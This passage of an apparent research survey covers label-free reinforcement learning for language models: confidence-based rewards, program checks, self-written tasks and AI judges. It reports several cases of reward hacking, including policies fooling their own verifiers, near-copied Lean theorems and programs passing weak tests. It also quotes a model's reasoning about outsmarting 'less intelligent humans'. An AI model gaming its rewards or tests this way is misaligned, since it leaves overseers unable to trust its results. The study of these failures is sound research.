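4. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from that group.

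Suppose rollout A scores 5 points higher than rollout B in two windows and 1 point lower in the other eight. A reward based on the average over the ten windows would favour A, whose average is 0.2 points higher, but SIF favours B because it scores higher in eight of the ten.

After training on MATH, SIF's final checkpoints averaged 26.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 39.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 45.3% for Qwen3-1.7B on the 12 benchmarks. Intuitor's best checkpoints scored 1.3, 4.7 and 1.8 points lower. This advantage matters because using the final checkpoint doesn't require labelled questions to decide when to stop training. TTRL's best checkpoint scored higher than SIF's final one on Llama, at 27.1%.

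SIF also outperformed GRPO with reference answers on both Qwen models, by 3.1 and 1.5 points. This is surprising, since SIF uses less information, and the labelled baseline may have been weaker than it could have been. For example, GRPO didn't have SIF's minimum length. A fairer test of the value of labels would give both methods the same filter.

Lu and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would fix Intuitor. In one comparison, Intuitor's accuracy peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. With only a minimum length added, it ended at 65.2%. SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. In another experiment, rewarding the two most confident rollouts in each group worked well for a time, but accuracy ended at 6.1%. SIF's pairwise comparisons therefore seem to contribute more than the length rule or the switch to rewards of 1 and 0.

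SIF slows the decline but may not prevent it. Between the middle and the end of one run, SIF's accuracy on training questions fell by 4.1 points, compared with 43.9 for Intuitor. The filter also raises the share of correct rollouts only slightly. At the end of training, 73.3% of the rollouts it kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all rollouts.

The method does not protect against an error that the policy makes with consistent confidence. If the policy is more certain in every window when it forgets to subtract the 9 rolls, the rollout ending in 84 wins every comparison. Tests so far have used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the runs in which a model adapted to test questions lasted 80 steps. The most stable majority-vote runs by He and colleagues lasted roughly 1,000 steps before collapsing, so showing that SIF has solved the problem will require much longer runs on larger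 models.

Training may be more stable when the policy judges its own work on a task that is easy to check, such as the Countdown arithmetic puzzles that He and colleagues tried. For other tasks, a small labelled validation set would at least show when accuracy starts to fall.

### Adding a separate verifier's score

Kwok and colleagues used LLM-as-a-Verifier to supply rewards from a separate model. Adding the verifier's score made training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on a robot task and 1.1 times on MATH, meaning that the runs needed about 44% and 9% less experience, respectively, to reach the same performance as without it.

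In both cases, the score supplemented an existing reward from the robot's environment or from matching the reference answer. The experiments therefore show that a training-free verifier can speed up training, particularly in robotics, but not that it can replace those rewards.

An extra score can help when every rollout fails, because a correctness reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If four wrong answers all get 0, a verifier that scores them 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 gives the policy differences to learn from. This helps only if the verifier tends to score the better attempts higher.

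The correctness reward also limits the harm from a bad verifier score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the verifier can add at most 0.2. A wrong answer with the highest verifier score gets 0.2, while a correct answer with the lowest gets 1, so the correct answer always has the larger advantage. If the verifier's score were the only reward, the wrong answer would have the larger advantage in this example.

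## Rewards from programs and other external checks

Training on a policy's own votes or confidence tends to collapse because nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes. An *external check* is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. If most rollouts for the bakery question end in 84, the majority vote rewards 84, but a calculator given 7 × 12 − 9 returns 75.

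### Why checking can be easier than answering

In the arithmetic game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 25 and the target is 41. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. That gives 7,680 expressions, although many are equivalent. Checking a proposed answer, such as 25 + 8 × 6 ÷ 3, only requires doing three operations and confirming that each number is used once.

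A computer could try all 7,680 expressions almost instantly, but a language model has to work through them in text, so finding an answer is much harder for it than checking one. Checking is also easier than finding in formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof that took years to find. But Xu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that in open-ended science, confirming an answer can be as hard as producing it.

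### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested whether a model can use this gap to train itself. They trained the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems, kept another 1,000 for validation, and compared three rewards:

- **Self-verification.** The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt that asked it to check the numbers used and the result.
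- **Entropy.** The reward was higher when the model was less uncertain over the whole rollout.
- **True labels.** A program evaluated the expression and applied the rules of the game.

Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the self-verification rewards began to agree less often with the program's rewards. He et al. attribute this to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of training problems the policy actually solved kept rising.

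This is a better result than that of majority voting on large sets of competition problems, where training collapsed. But agreement of just over 50% would be a low standard. If the policy solves 40% of the problems, a verifier that rejects every answer agrees with the program 60% of the time. The runs also lasted only about 500 to 600 steps, so a later collapse is still possible.

The model checked the Countdown answers, so the reward was self-assessed. The experiment shows that self-assessment can work better on a task where checking is easy. It doesn't show that Countdown needs self-assessment, because a program can easily check the answers and give perfect rewards without human labels.

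The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the untuned model's final accuracy, and rose to over 80% with either of two checking prompts. The untuned model succeeded only with the more detailed prompt, which included an instruction not to look for a new expression. Self-verification may therefore depend on earlier instruction tuning, which often uses human-written or human-rated answers.

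### A model that writes its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the human-written questions as well as the answers. Their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), uses one model to write and solve programming tasks, and Python to check the solutions.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that Python returns. Suppose the program finds the second-largest number in a list, so that the input [4, 9, 2] gives 4. AZR can turn programs like this into three kinds of task:

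| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | How Python marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [4, 9, 2] | The output, 4 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and 4 | A suitable input, such as [1, 4, 7] | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program | Runs it on examples the model has not seen |

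Before using a task, AZR checks that the program runs without errors, uses no software packages listed as risky, and gives the same output twice. The model then gets a reward for solving tasks and another for writing useful ones. A task earns nothing if the model solves it every time or never. Otherwise, it earns 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved in half of them earns 0.5. The formula gives the highest rewards to tasks the model only occasionally solves, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

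The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model wrote the rest, although it had already learned from human text and code. The table compares AZR with two systems trained on human-curated problems, ORZ in mathematics and AceCoder in programming. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model and training | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
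|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | – | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AZR | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | – | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, AZR | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

AZR's best score, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above ORZ, the best earlier system in the comparison. But that version of AZR started from the coding version of the model. When AZR started from the same model as ORZ, it scored 1.8 points below ORZ. Most of AZR's advantage over AceCoder was in mathematics, which AceCoder hadn't trained on. AZR therefore replaced a large set of curated problems with little or no loss of accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show that self-written tasks are better than human-written ones.

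The overall improvement grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4% when trained only to solve tasks, only 1.4 points lower than when it was also trained to write better ones.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also reported that the Llama model sometimes produced worrying text while reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. A few such passages from one model are weak evidence of a dangerous goal. However, AZR rewards only the answer and its format, so nothing in the training would discourage this reasoning if it led to correct answers.

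### Successors that bring human problems back

AZR rewards difficult tasks, but a difficult task may teach nothing useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead compares two gradients, the changes to the model's weights that would make particular solutions more likely. One comes from the solution to the proposed task, and the other from worked solutions to 32 human-curated mathematics problems. The closer their directions, the higher the reward for proposing the task. The study reran AZR's training from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

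| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Rewards for solving tasks only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| AZR | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4% | 50.4% |

These scores come from different benchmarks than the original AZR results, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The results for AZR and *CompassPlay* are averages over three runs, while the solving-only result comes from one. *CompassPlay*'s lead over AZR in coding is larger than the variation between runs. Its 2.7-point lead in mathematics is less certain because its scores there had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. AZR's difficulty reward did not improve the mathematics score over training the model only to solve tasks.

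The same study shows that a perfect checker does not prevent reward hacking. In an experiment with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the model had to invent theorems related to one it had already proved. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near copies of the original, many with only the names changed. The proofs were valid, so Lean accepted them. The researchers suppressed the copying by reducing the reward for theorems that resembled the original.

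*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) guided self-play with 146 real programming problems that the model had failed to solve even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model wrote an easier version of one of these problems, then a harder version of the problem it had written. This raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved within 20 attempts by 2.5% compared with AZR, and worked roughly as well as training directly on the full set of 601 real problems. Both successors improved on AZR by reintroducing some human data, though far less than the tens of thousands of problems used by ORZ or AceCoder.

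### When passing a test proves little

External checks often give stronger evidence of failure than of success. Suppose a policy has to write a program that takes the number of boxes, the rolls per box and the rolls sold, and returns the number of rolls left. The only test uses 7 boxes of 12 rolls with none sold, so the correct answer is 84. A program that returns 19 is certainly wrong. A program that ignores sales returns 84 and passes, although it would fail a test with 9 rolls sold.

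Checking whether two programs are equivalent shows the same asymmetry. One input that produces different outputs proves that they differ, but however many outputs match, the programs could still differ on an untested input. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) therefore requires a formal proof when a model claims that two programs are equivalent.

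Xu and colleagues measured how often partial checks accept wrong answers from Qwen3-4B. They used programming problems from TACO, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and competition mathematics problems from OlympiadBench.

| Benchmark | Check | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
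| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and rule checks | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench | The model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The TACO tests rejected most wrong answers, but nearly two thirds of the answers they accepted were wrong because correct answers were rare. The figures imply that about 62 of every 1,000 answers were correct. The tests would reject about 825 of the 938 wrong answers and accept the other 113, nearly twice the number of correct ones.

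He et al. argue that external checks scale better than intrinsic rewards because they stay equally reliable as the model improves. This is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but less true of an incomplete test suite, because the policy can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Xu et al. warn that wrong answers become more likely to pass as training continues.

### Learning only from failures

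Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, makes rejected rollouts less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. Suppose four programs for the bakery task produce these results:

| Program | Test result | GRPO advantage | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | +1 | No direct change |
| Ignores sales | Pass | +1 | No direct change |
| Returns 19 | Fail | −1 | Makes it less likely |
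| Crashes | Fail | −1 | Makes it less likely |

GRPO reinforces the program that ignores sales as strongly as it reinforces the correct one. NOPO doesn't directly reinforce either program, but it can't distinguish them either. Making the failures less likely may make both programs more likely.

Two features limit the updates. First, the pressure on a rejected rollout weakens as its probability falls below its original level. For a rollout $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

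$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one and $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure weakens. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient with respect to the rollout's log-probability is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

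Second, NOPO multiplies the update by the share of rollouts in the group that passed, which is 0.5 in the example. If every rollout fails, the update is zero, because the failures don't indicate what the policy should do instead.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, sampling 16 rollouts per problem. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the smaller model solved 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The larger model scored 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. The results for a single attempt are very different, as the figures for Qwen3-4B show:

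| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

NOPO made the model more likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, but hardly changed the quality of a single attempt. On these two benchmarks, GRPO would be better for someone who needs only one answer, even though it sometimes rewards wrong answers. NOPO would help if the user can generate hundreds of answers and has a good way to pick a correct one, but the public tests used in training are not enough for that.

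NOPO also depends on the checker finding errors. On OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own answers and caught few mistakes, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 1.6 points and did slightly worse than GRPO with Qwen3-8B.

### Checks that models write

Models can also write the checks. *CoSPlay* (2026) has a model write both programs and unit tests (small tests of particular inputs), then uses the number of passes to filter and refine the programs without changing the model's weights. Running a test is an external check of what the program does, but the expected output still comes from the model. If the model misreads the bakery problem, it may write a program that ignores sales and a test that expects 84 after 9 rolls have been sold, and the program will pass because both contain the same mistake.

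*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses correctness labels to improve the checks. A language model drafts Python functions that accept or reject answers, then revises the functions over 20 rounds of search, using examples they misjudged. The final sets contain one to six functions. On the AIME mathematics problems, the search raised GPT-5.4's F1 score, which accounts for both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, from 38.8 to 80.1 out of 100.

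That score comes from the labelled answers used to develop the functions, so new answers are a better test. On answers from a different model, the same functions scored 74.8 in mathematics, which suggests that they work beyond the answers used to develop them. On ComplexFuncBench, a test of multi-step software calls, GPT-5.4's functions improved from 30.1 to 85.1 on the development answers but scored 49.7 on the other model's answers, no better than the first draft did on those answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using such functions as rewards but do not test them in reinforcement learning. If that works, a limited set of labels could support checks on many new answers, much as human comparisons do in a reward model.

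### People still define success

A program can apply a rule perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. If a Countdown checker tested only whether an expression equals 41, the policy could get the reward by writing "41". Somebody has to specify that the expression must use each of the given numbers exactly once.

Software tasks need more of this work, and someone must also build environments where the code can run. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) avoids human-written issue descriptions and test suites by having agents create and repair bugs, but it still uses real codebases. The paper also warns that agents that can insert bugs and weaken tests could be misused to produce vulnerable code. In *SWE-growth* (2026), the bug-writing model learns from resolved issues that come with test specifications and developers' fixes.

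Human-written tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Verified found that tests reject correct solutions for at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about one in six. The audit looked at problems that models often failed, so its error rate shouldn't be applied to software tests in general.

A benchmark with such faults underestimates what models can do, and a reward with the same faults would train models to avoid some correct answers. Suppose a test requires a function name that the issue never mentions. A correct repair with another name would get 0, and if other rollouts used the expected name, GRPO would make the correct repair less likely. NOPO would do the same, because it treats every failed test as reliable evidence of an error. Xu and colleagues report that their public tests never rejected a correct answer. They assume that the tests check only what a correct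 answer must satisfy, but the audit shows that this assumption can fail.

### What programs cannot decide

External checks cover only part of what makes an answer helpful. For the story about the bear and the seal, a program could confirm that both animals appear and that the story has fewer than 500 words. A story that failed either check would have a clear fault, but one that passed could still be dull or unsuitable for a child. Checks are similarly limited for a letter of condolence or an explanation for a nervous patient, because success depends on how the reader responds.

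Answers to questions of value are even harder to check with a program. If someone asks whether to tell a friend a painful truth, a program can check the format of the reply, but it can't determine how to balance honesty against kindness. People who have considered the same facts may also disagree about the best answer. A developer could turn one view into a list of rules, but the program would then be applying that developer's judgement.

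AZR's gains carry over from programming to mathematics, but a computer can check answers in both subjects. The gains are therefore no evidence that practice on programs would make a model more considerate. Rewards for qualities like this still have to start from a judgement about which answer is better.

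## Replacing human preference labels with a model's judgements

When no program can judge the answers, as with the story about the bear and the seal, RLHF relies on paid people to choose between them. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to choose instead, then trains on its choices as if they were human preference labels. RLAIF is a harder test for training-free verification than mathematics or programming, because only people's opinions can show whether the model chose well.

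### From written principles to AI labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced the idea in *Constitutional AI* to make a model less harmful. In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle from a written list, and revised it. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the revised answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to a prompt, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle from the list. These choices became the preference labels for a reward model.

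People wrote the principles and still supplied the preference labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than RLHF models of similar helpfulness. This is good evidence for replacing human labels on harmlessness, where a short list of rules covers much of what developers want, but much weaker evidence for replacing them on helpfulness.

Anthropic has since changed what it means by a constitution. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the 2022 version as a list of principles to sample during training, and a document that came to light in late 2025 as an explanation of who the company's model Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training to make Claude follow the later document. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that the company published a new version in January 2026. Training a model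 on a description of good character is different from having a model label pairs, so the newer documents aren't evidence of how well AI labels work.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared model and human labels more directly in *RLAIF*. They asked a general-purpose model which of two summaries was better, trained a reward model on its choices, and then used reinforcement learning as usual. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% after training on human labels. In another test, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. The starting model for the summaries had still learned from examples that people wrote.

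The Google team also tried using the judge's scores directly, without a reward model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that this takes a lot of computation, because a large judge has to score every new answer during training.

Another approach is to give the reward model a set of written principles along with each answer, as Sun, Shen and colleagues did in *SALMON* (2023). A developer who notices an unwanted behaviour can add a principle against it without collecting new labels. The team wrote only 31 principles and six worked examples, but every label depended on them.

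### One self-rewarding round

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, went further and had the policy judge its own answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A round of self-rewarding then worked as follows:

1. **Write prompts.** A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, read eight sample prompts and wrote a new one, such as a request for a story about a bear and a seal.
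2. **Sample answers.** The policy wrote four answers.
3. **Score them.** The same policy read each answer with a five-point rubric, gave a short justification, and wrote a score. It did this three times per answer, and the method averaged the scores.
4. **Form a pair.** The answer with the highest average became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the scores were equal, the method discarded the pair.
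5. **Train.** The policy learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.
6. **Repeat.** The updated policy wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

Suppose the four stories have average scores of 3.33, 4.00, 4.67 and 3.67. The third story becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the first becomes the rejected answer $y_l$, while the other two drop out. DPO then minimises

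$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $h(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the round began, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the change in each answer's probability in place of its score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in this study, doubling the probability of the preferred story and halving that of the rejected one raises the predicted preference from 50% to about 53%, so training continues to push the two apart.

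The rubric gave an answer one point each for being relevant, covering most of the question, answering it usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. Before the model had seen any scoring examples, its scores ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with this rubric and 26.6% of the time with a differently worded five-point prompt.

The scoring examples depended on people too. Yuan and colleagues had the model write the evaluations but kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7% without more human data. More than four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from examples filtered using human rankings.

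### What self-rewarding achieved

The first round produced 3,964 training pairs and the second 6,942. After each round, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-rewarding to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained from the same base model with more than a million human annotations, scored 13.9%.

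The two models differed in much more than the source of their preference labels, so the result doesn't show that the model's labels were better than human ones. The self-rewarding model's answers also became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the scores. The gains didn't extend to every kind of task. On MT-Bench, the combined score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10.

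Three researchers from the team compared each version of the policy with a model trained only on the human-written answers, using 50 of the test prompts and without knowing which model had written which answer. The later versions won by larger margins, in line with GPT-4's judgements. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a large improvement, but the researchers had built the system and may have judged answers by the same standards it was trained on.

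A later test raises doubts about how well the method works without its human examples. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it without the initial supervised training to Qwen3-8B, a newer and stronger model that could already follow instructions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell slightly, from 55.1% to 53.7%. The human examples may have been essential to the original gains, or the method may improve a model less when it is already good at these tasks.

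### Rewarding wins and consistent judging

In Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning (SERL), Ou and colleagues replace scores out of five with direct comparisons, which they consider more reliable. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers. It then compares each of the six possible pairs four times, reversing the order in half of the comparisons, which gives 24 judgements per prompt.

The answers earn rewards for winning. Suppose the policy's judgements of four stories come out like this:

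| Story | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Total wins | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | +1.37 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 4 | 7 | +0.34 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 5 | −0.34 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | −1.37 |

Each judgement also earns a reward of +1 if the winner ranks above the loser in the overall table, or −1 if it ranks below. A judgement for A over D earns +1, and the one for B over A earns −1. In this example, 18 of the 24 judgements agree with the overall ranking. The policy learns both to write answers that win and to make judgements that agree with the majority of its own.

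Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way without using reference answers or preference labels. The table compares SERL with other methods on AlpacaEval 2.0. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 successor to self-rewarding, also trains the judge. Online-DPO here uses the policy's own comparisons. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if answer length made no difference.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
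|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| Self-Rewarding, without human examples | 53.7% | 51.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding, without human examples | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Online-DPO | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| SERL | 69.9% | 59.9% |

SERL also won 62.8% of comparisons with the starting model on news summaries and 61.5% on stories, counting a tie as half a win. It won only 50.5% of story comparisons with Online-DPO, so its more elaborate rewards made no clear difference on that task.

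Without the reward for consistency, SERL kept less than a third of its gain, with a length-controlled win rate of 54.5%. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong: if the policy always prefers flowery stories, every judgement in favour of one agrees with its overall ranking and earns +1. This is another form of sharpening, applied to the policy's preferences. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) similarly finds that rewards from a policy's own outputs are most inaccurate when the policy is confident but mistaken.

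Ou and colleagues also trained a model on human-written summaries, rewarding it for overlapping with their wording. SERL won 99.2% of comparisons with this model, a gap they attribute to unreliable human annotations or to reward hacking. However, the model's summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, which made it a weak baseline. Copying the wording of one reference summary is also very different from learning which summaries people prefer. To show that SERL can replace preference labels, researchers would have to train the same model on human choices between summaries and ask people to compare the results.

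### When the judge is easy to fool

For most open-ended tasks, nobody can count how often a policy has fooled its judge. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, tested a similar method, called RLSR, on mathematics, where a program could detect the judge's mistakes. They kept one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B fixed as the judge and trained another on its verdicts.

On Countdown puzzles, the researchers tried four prompts for the judge. All four worked well early in training, but under the three less explicit prompts, the policy then learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Only the most explicit prompt gave results similar to training with a program that checks answers. Both methods improved on the starting model by about 20%.

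GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was harder to fool and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. It helped a model improve from 50% to 67% on the qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on that test, so a judge can sometimes improve a model that is better at the task than the judge is. This works because checking an integral is easier than finding it, but there is no comparable shortcut for judging whether a story is moving.

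These experiments therefore show that a model's judgements can depend on how its prompt is worded, but they are not evidence that a model can replace human preferences. Simonds and colleagues could find the explicit wording because they used a program to detect when the other wordings failed. A developer training a model to write stories would need people to notice the same problem.

### Scores from people and scores from models

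The results so far come from very different kinds of judges:

| Method | Source of preference labels or scores | Who judged the results | Compared with training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A model, for harmlessness | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| *RLAIF* | A model | Human raters | Yes |
| Self-Rewarding | The policy | GPT-4, and researchers on 50 prompts | Only through separately developed models |
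| SERL | The policy | Other models | No |

The first two studies give the best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones, because people compared the two kinds of training. The more recent methods use less human data, but most of the evidence for them comes from models.

A model's verdict is weaker evidence than a human's because the judge used in training and the judge used for testing may share biases. If both overrate confident answers, training will make the policy sound more confident, and the test score will go up even if readers find the answers no better. Using a different model for the test reduces this problem only if the two models have different biases.

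Ou and colleagues checked their summary results with both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and got very similar verdicts. But OpenAI made both models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them. Some of the verdicts also look odd. For example, GPT-4o preferred stories by the untrained Qwen3-8B to those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time. The small model may write better stories, but this result is surprising enough to need confirmation from human readers.

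### How often people agree with each other

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a model can't reasonably be expected to agree with all of them.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other, because each person sometimes takes the minority view. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 understood the experts' preferences better than they did.

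A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each expert picks the more popular answer with probability $p$, independently and equally often for every pair. Two experts then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For two experts to agree 81% of the time, $p$, the chance that each picks the more popular answer, must be about 0.89. If GPT-4 agrees with individual experts 85% of the time, it would pick the more popular answer about 94% of the time, compared with about 97% for a majority vote among three experts. On these assumptions, one label from GPT-4 is more reliable than one from an expert and slightly less reliable than a vote among three.

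The assumptions favour the model. Asking more people helps because their mistakes are partly independent, but repeated labels from one model share its biases, which a policy can learn to exploit. People also split almost evenly on some pairs of answers because they want different things. For those pairs, the size of the split is more useful to know than which answer is more popular, and a single preference label cannot record it.

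Yuan and colleagues measured their 81.7% agreement on a different set of human rankings, so it can't be compared directly with any of these figures. It is high enough to make the method plausible, but the policy reproduced the full human ordering of a set of answers for only 14.3% of prompts.

### Length, position and a model's own style

Average agreement can also conceal biases in particular directions, and training amplifies a bias if the policy can change its answers to benefit from it. Length is the easiest to exploit. The effect is large on AlpacaEval 2.0, as the results that Ou and colleagues give for four models show:

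| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,487 | 44.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,873 | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,100 | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after SERL | 3,017 | 69.9% | 59.9% |

Qwen3-8B scores 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ordinary win rate but 5 points lower when the score is adjusted for answer length. A developer who trained on the unadjusted judgements could mistake longer answers for better ones.

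Correcting for length also cuts SERL's improvement from 14.8 points to 7.5. This drop is harder to explain, because training made the policy's answers slightly shorter on average. The length-controlled figure is still the safer estimate.

SERL uses two rules to control length during training. The first counts a comparison only if the winner is between 80% and 120% as long as the loser, and the second multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-word story that beats a 100-word one counts as 0.91 of a win, and a 90-word story that beats a 100-word one counts as 1.11. The average summary stayed at around 600 tokens with these rules, but grew to more than 1,000 within a few training steps without them.

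The remedy fixed the worst of the length bias but didn't remove it completely. In the final tests, SERL's summaries were 12% longer than the starting model's, and its stories were 21% longer. GPT-4o compared them without any length correction, so some of SERL's wins may be due to their length.

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict for only 65% of pairs. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. Newer judges may do better. Pairs with a clear winner should be less affected, but a policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar.

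The usual remedy is to compare each pair in both orders. Yuan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as a tie in testing, and SERL reverses half of its comparisons in training. When Ou and colleagues removed the reversals, the judge began to favour the second answer. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 59.9% to 54.0%, erasing more than three quarters of SERL's gain. The remedy brings a large benefit for little compute, although each pair now needs at least two judgements.

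*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure that self-preference was the cause. Stronger evidence comes from the medical-image study by Jin and colleagues, in which judges were more lenient towards their own errors.

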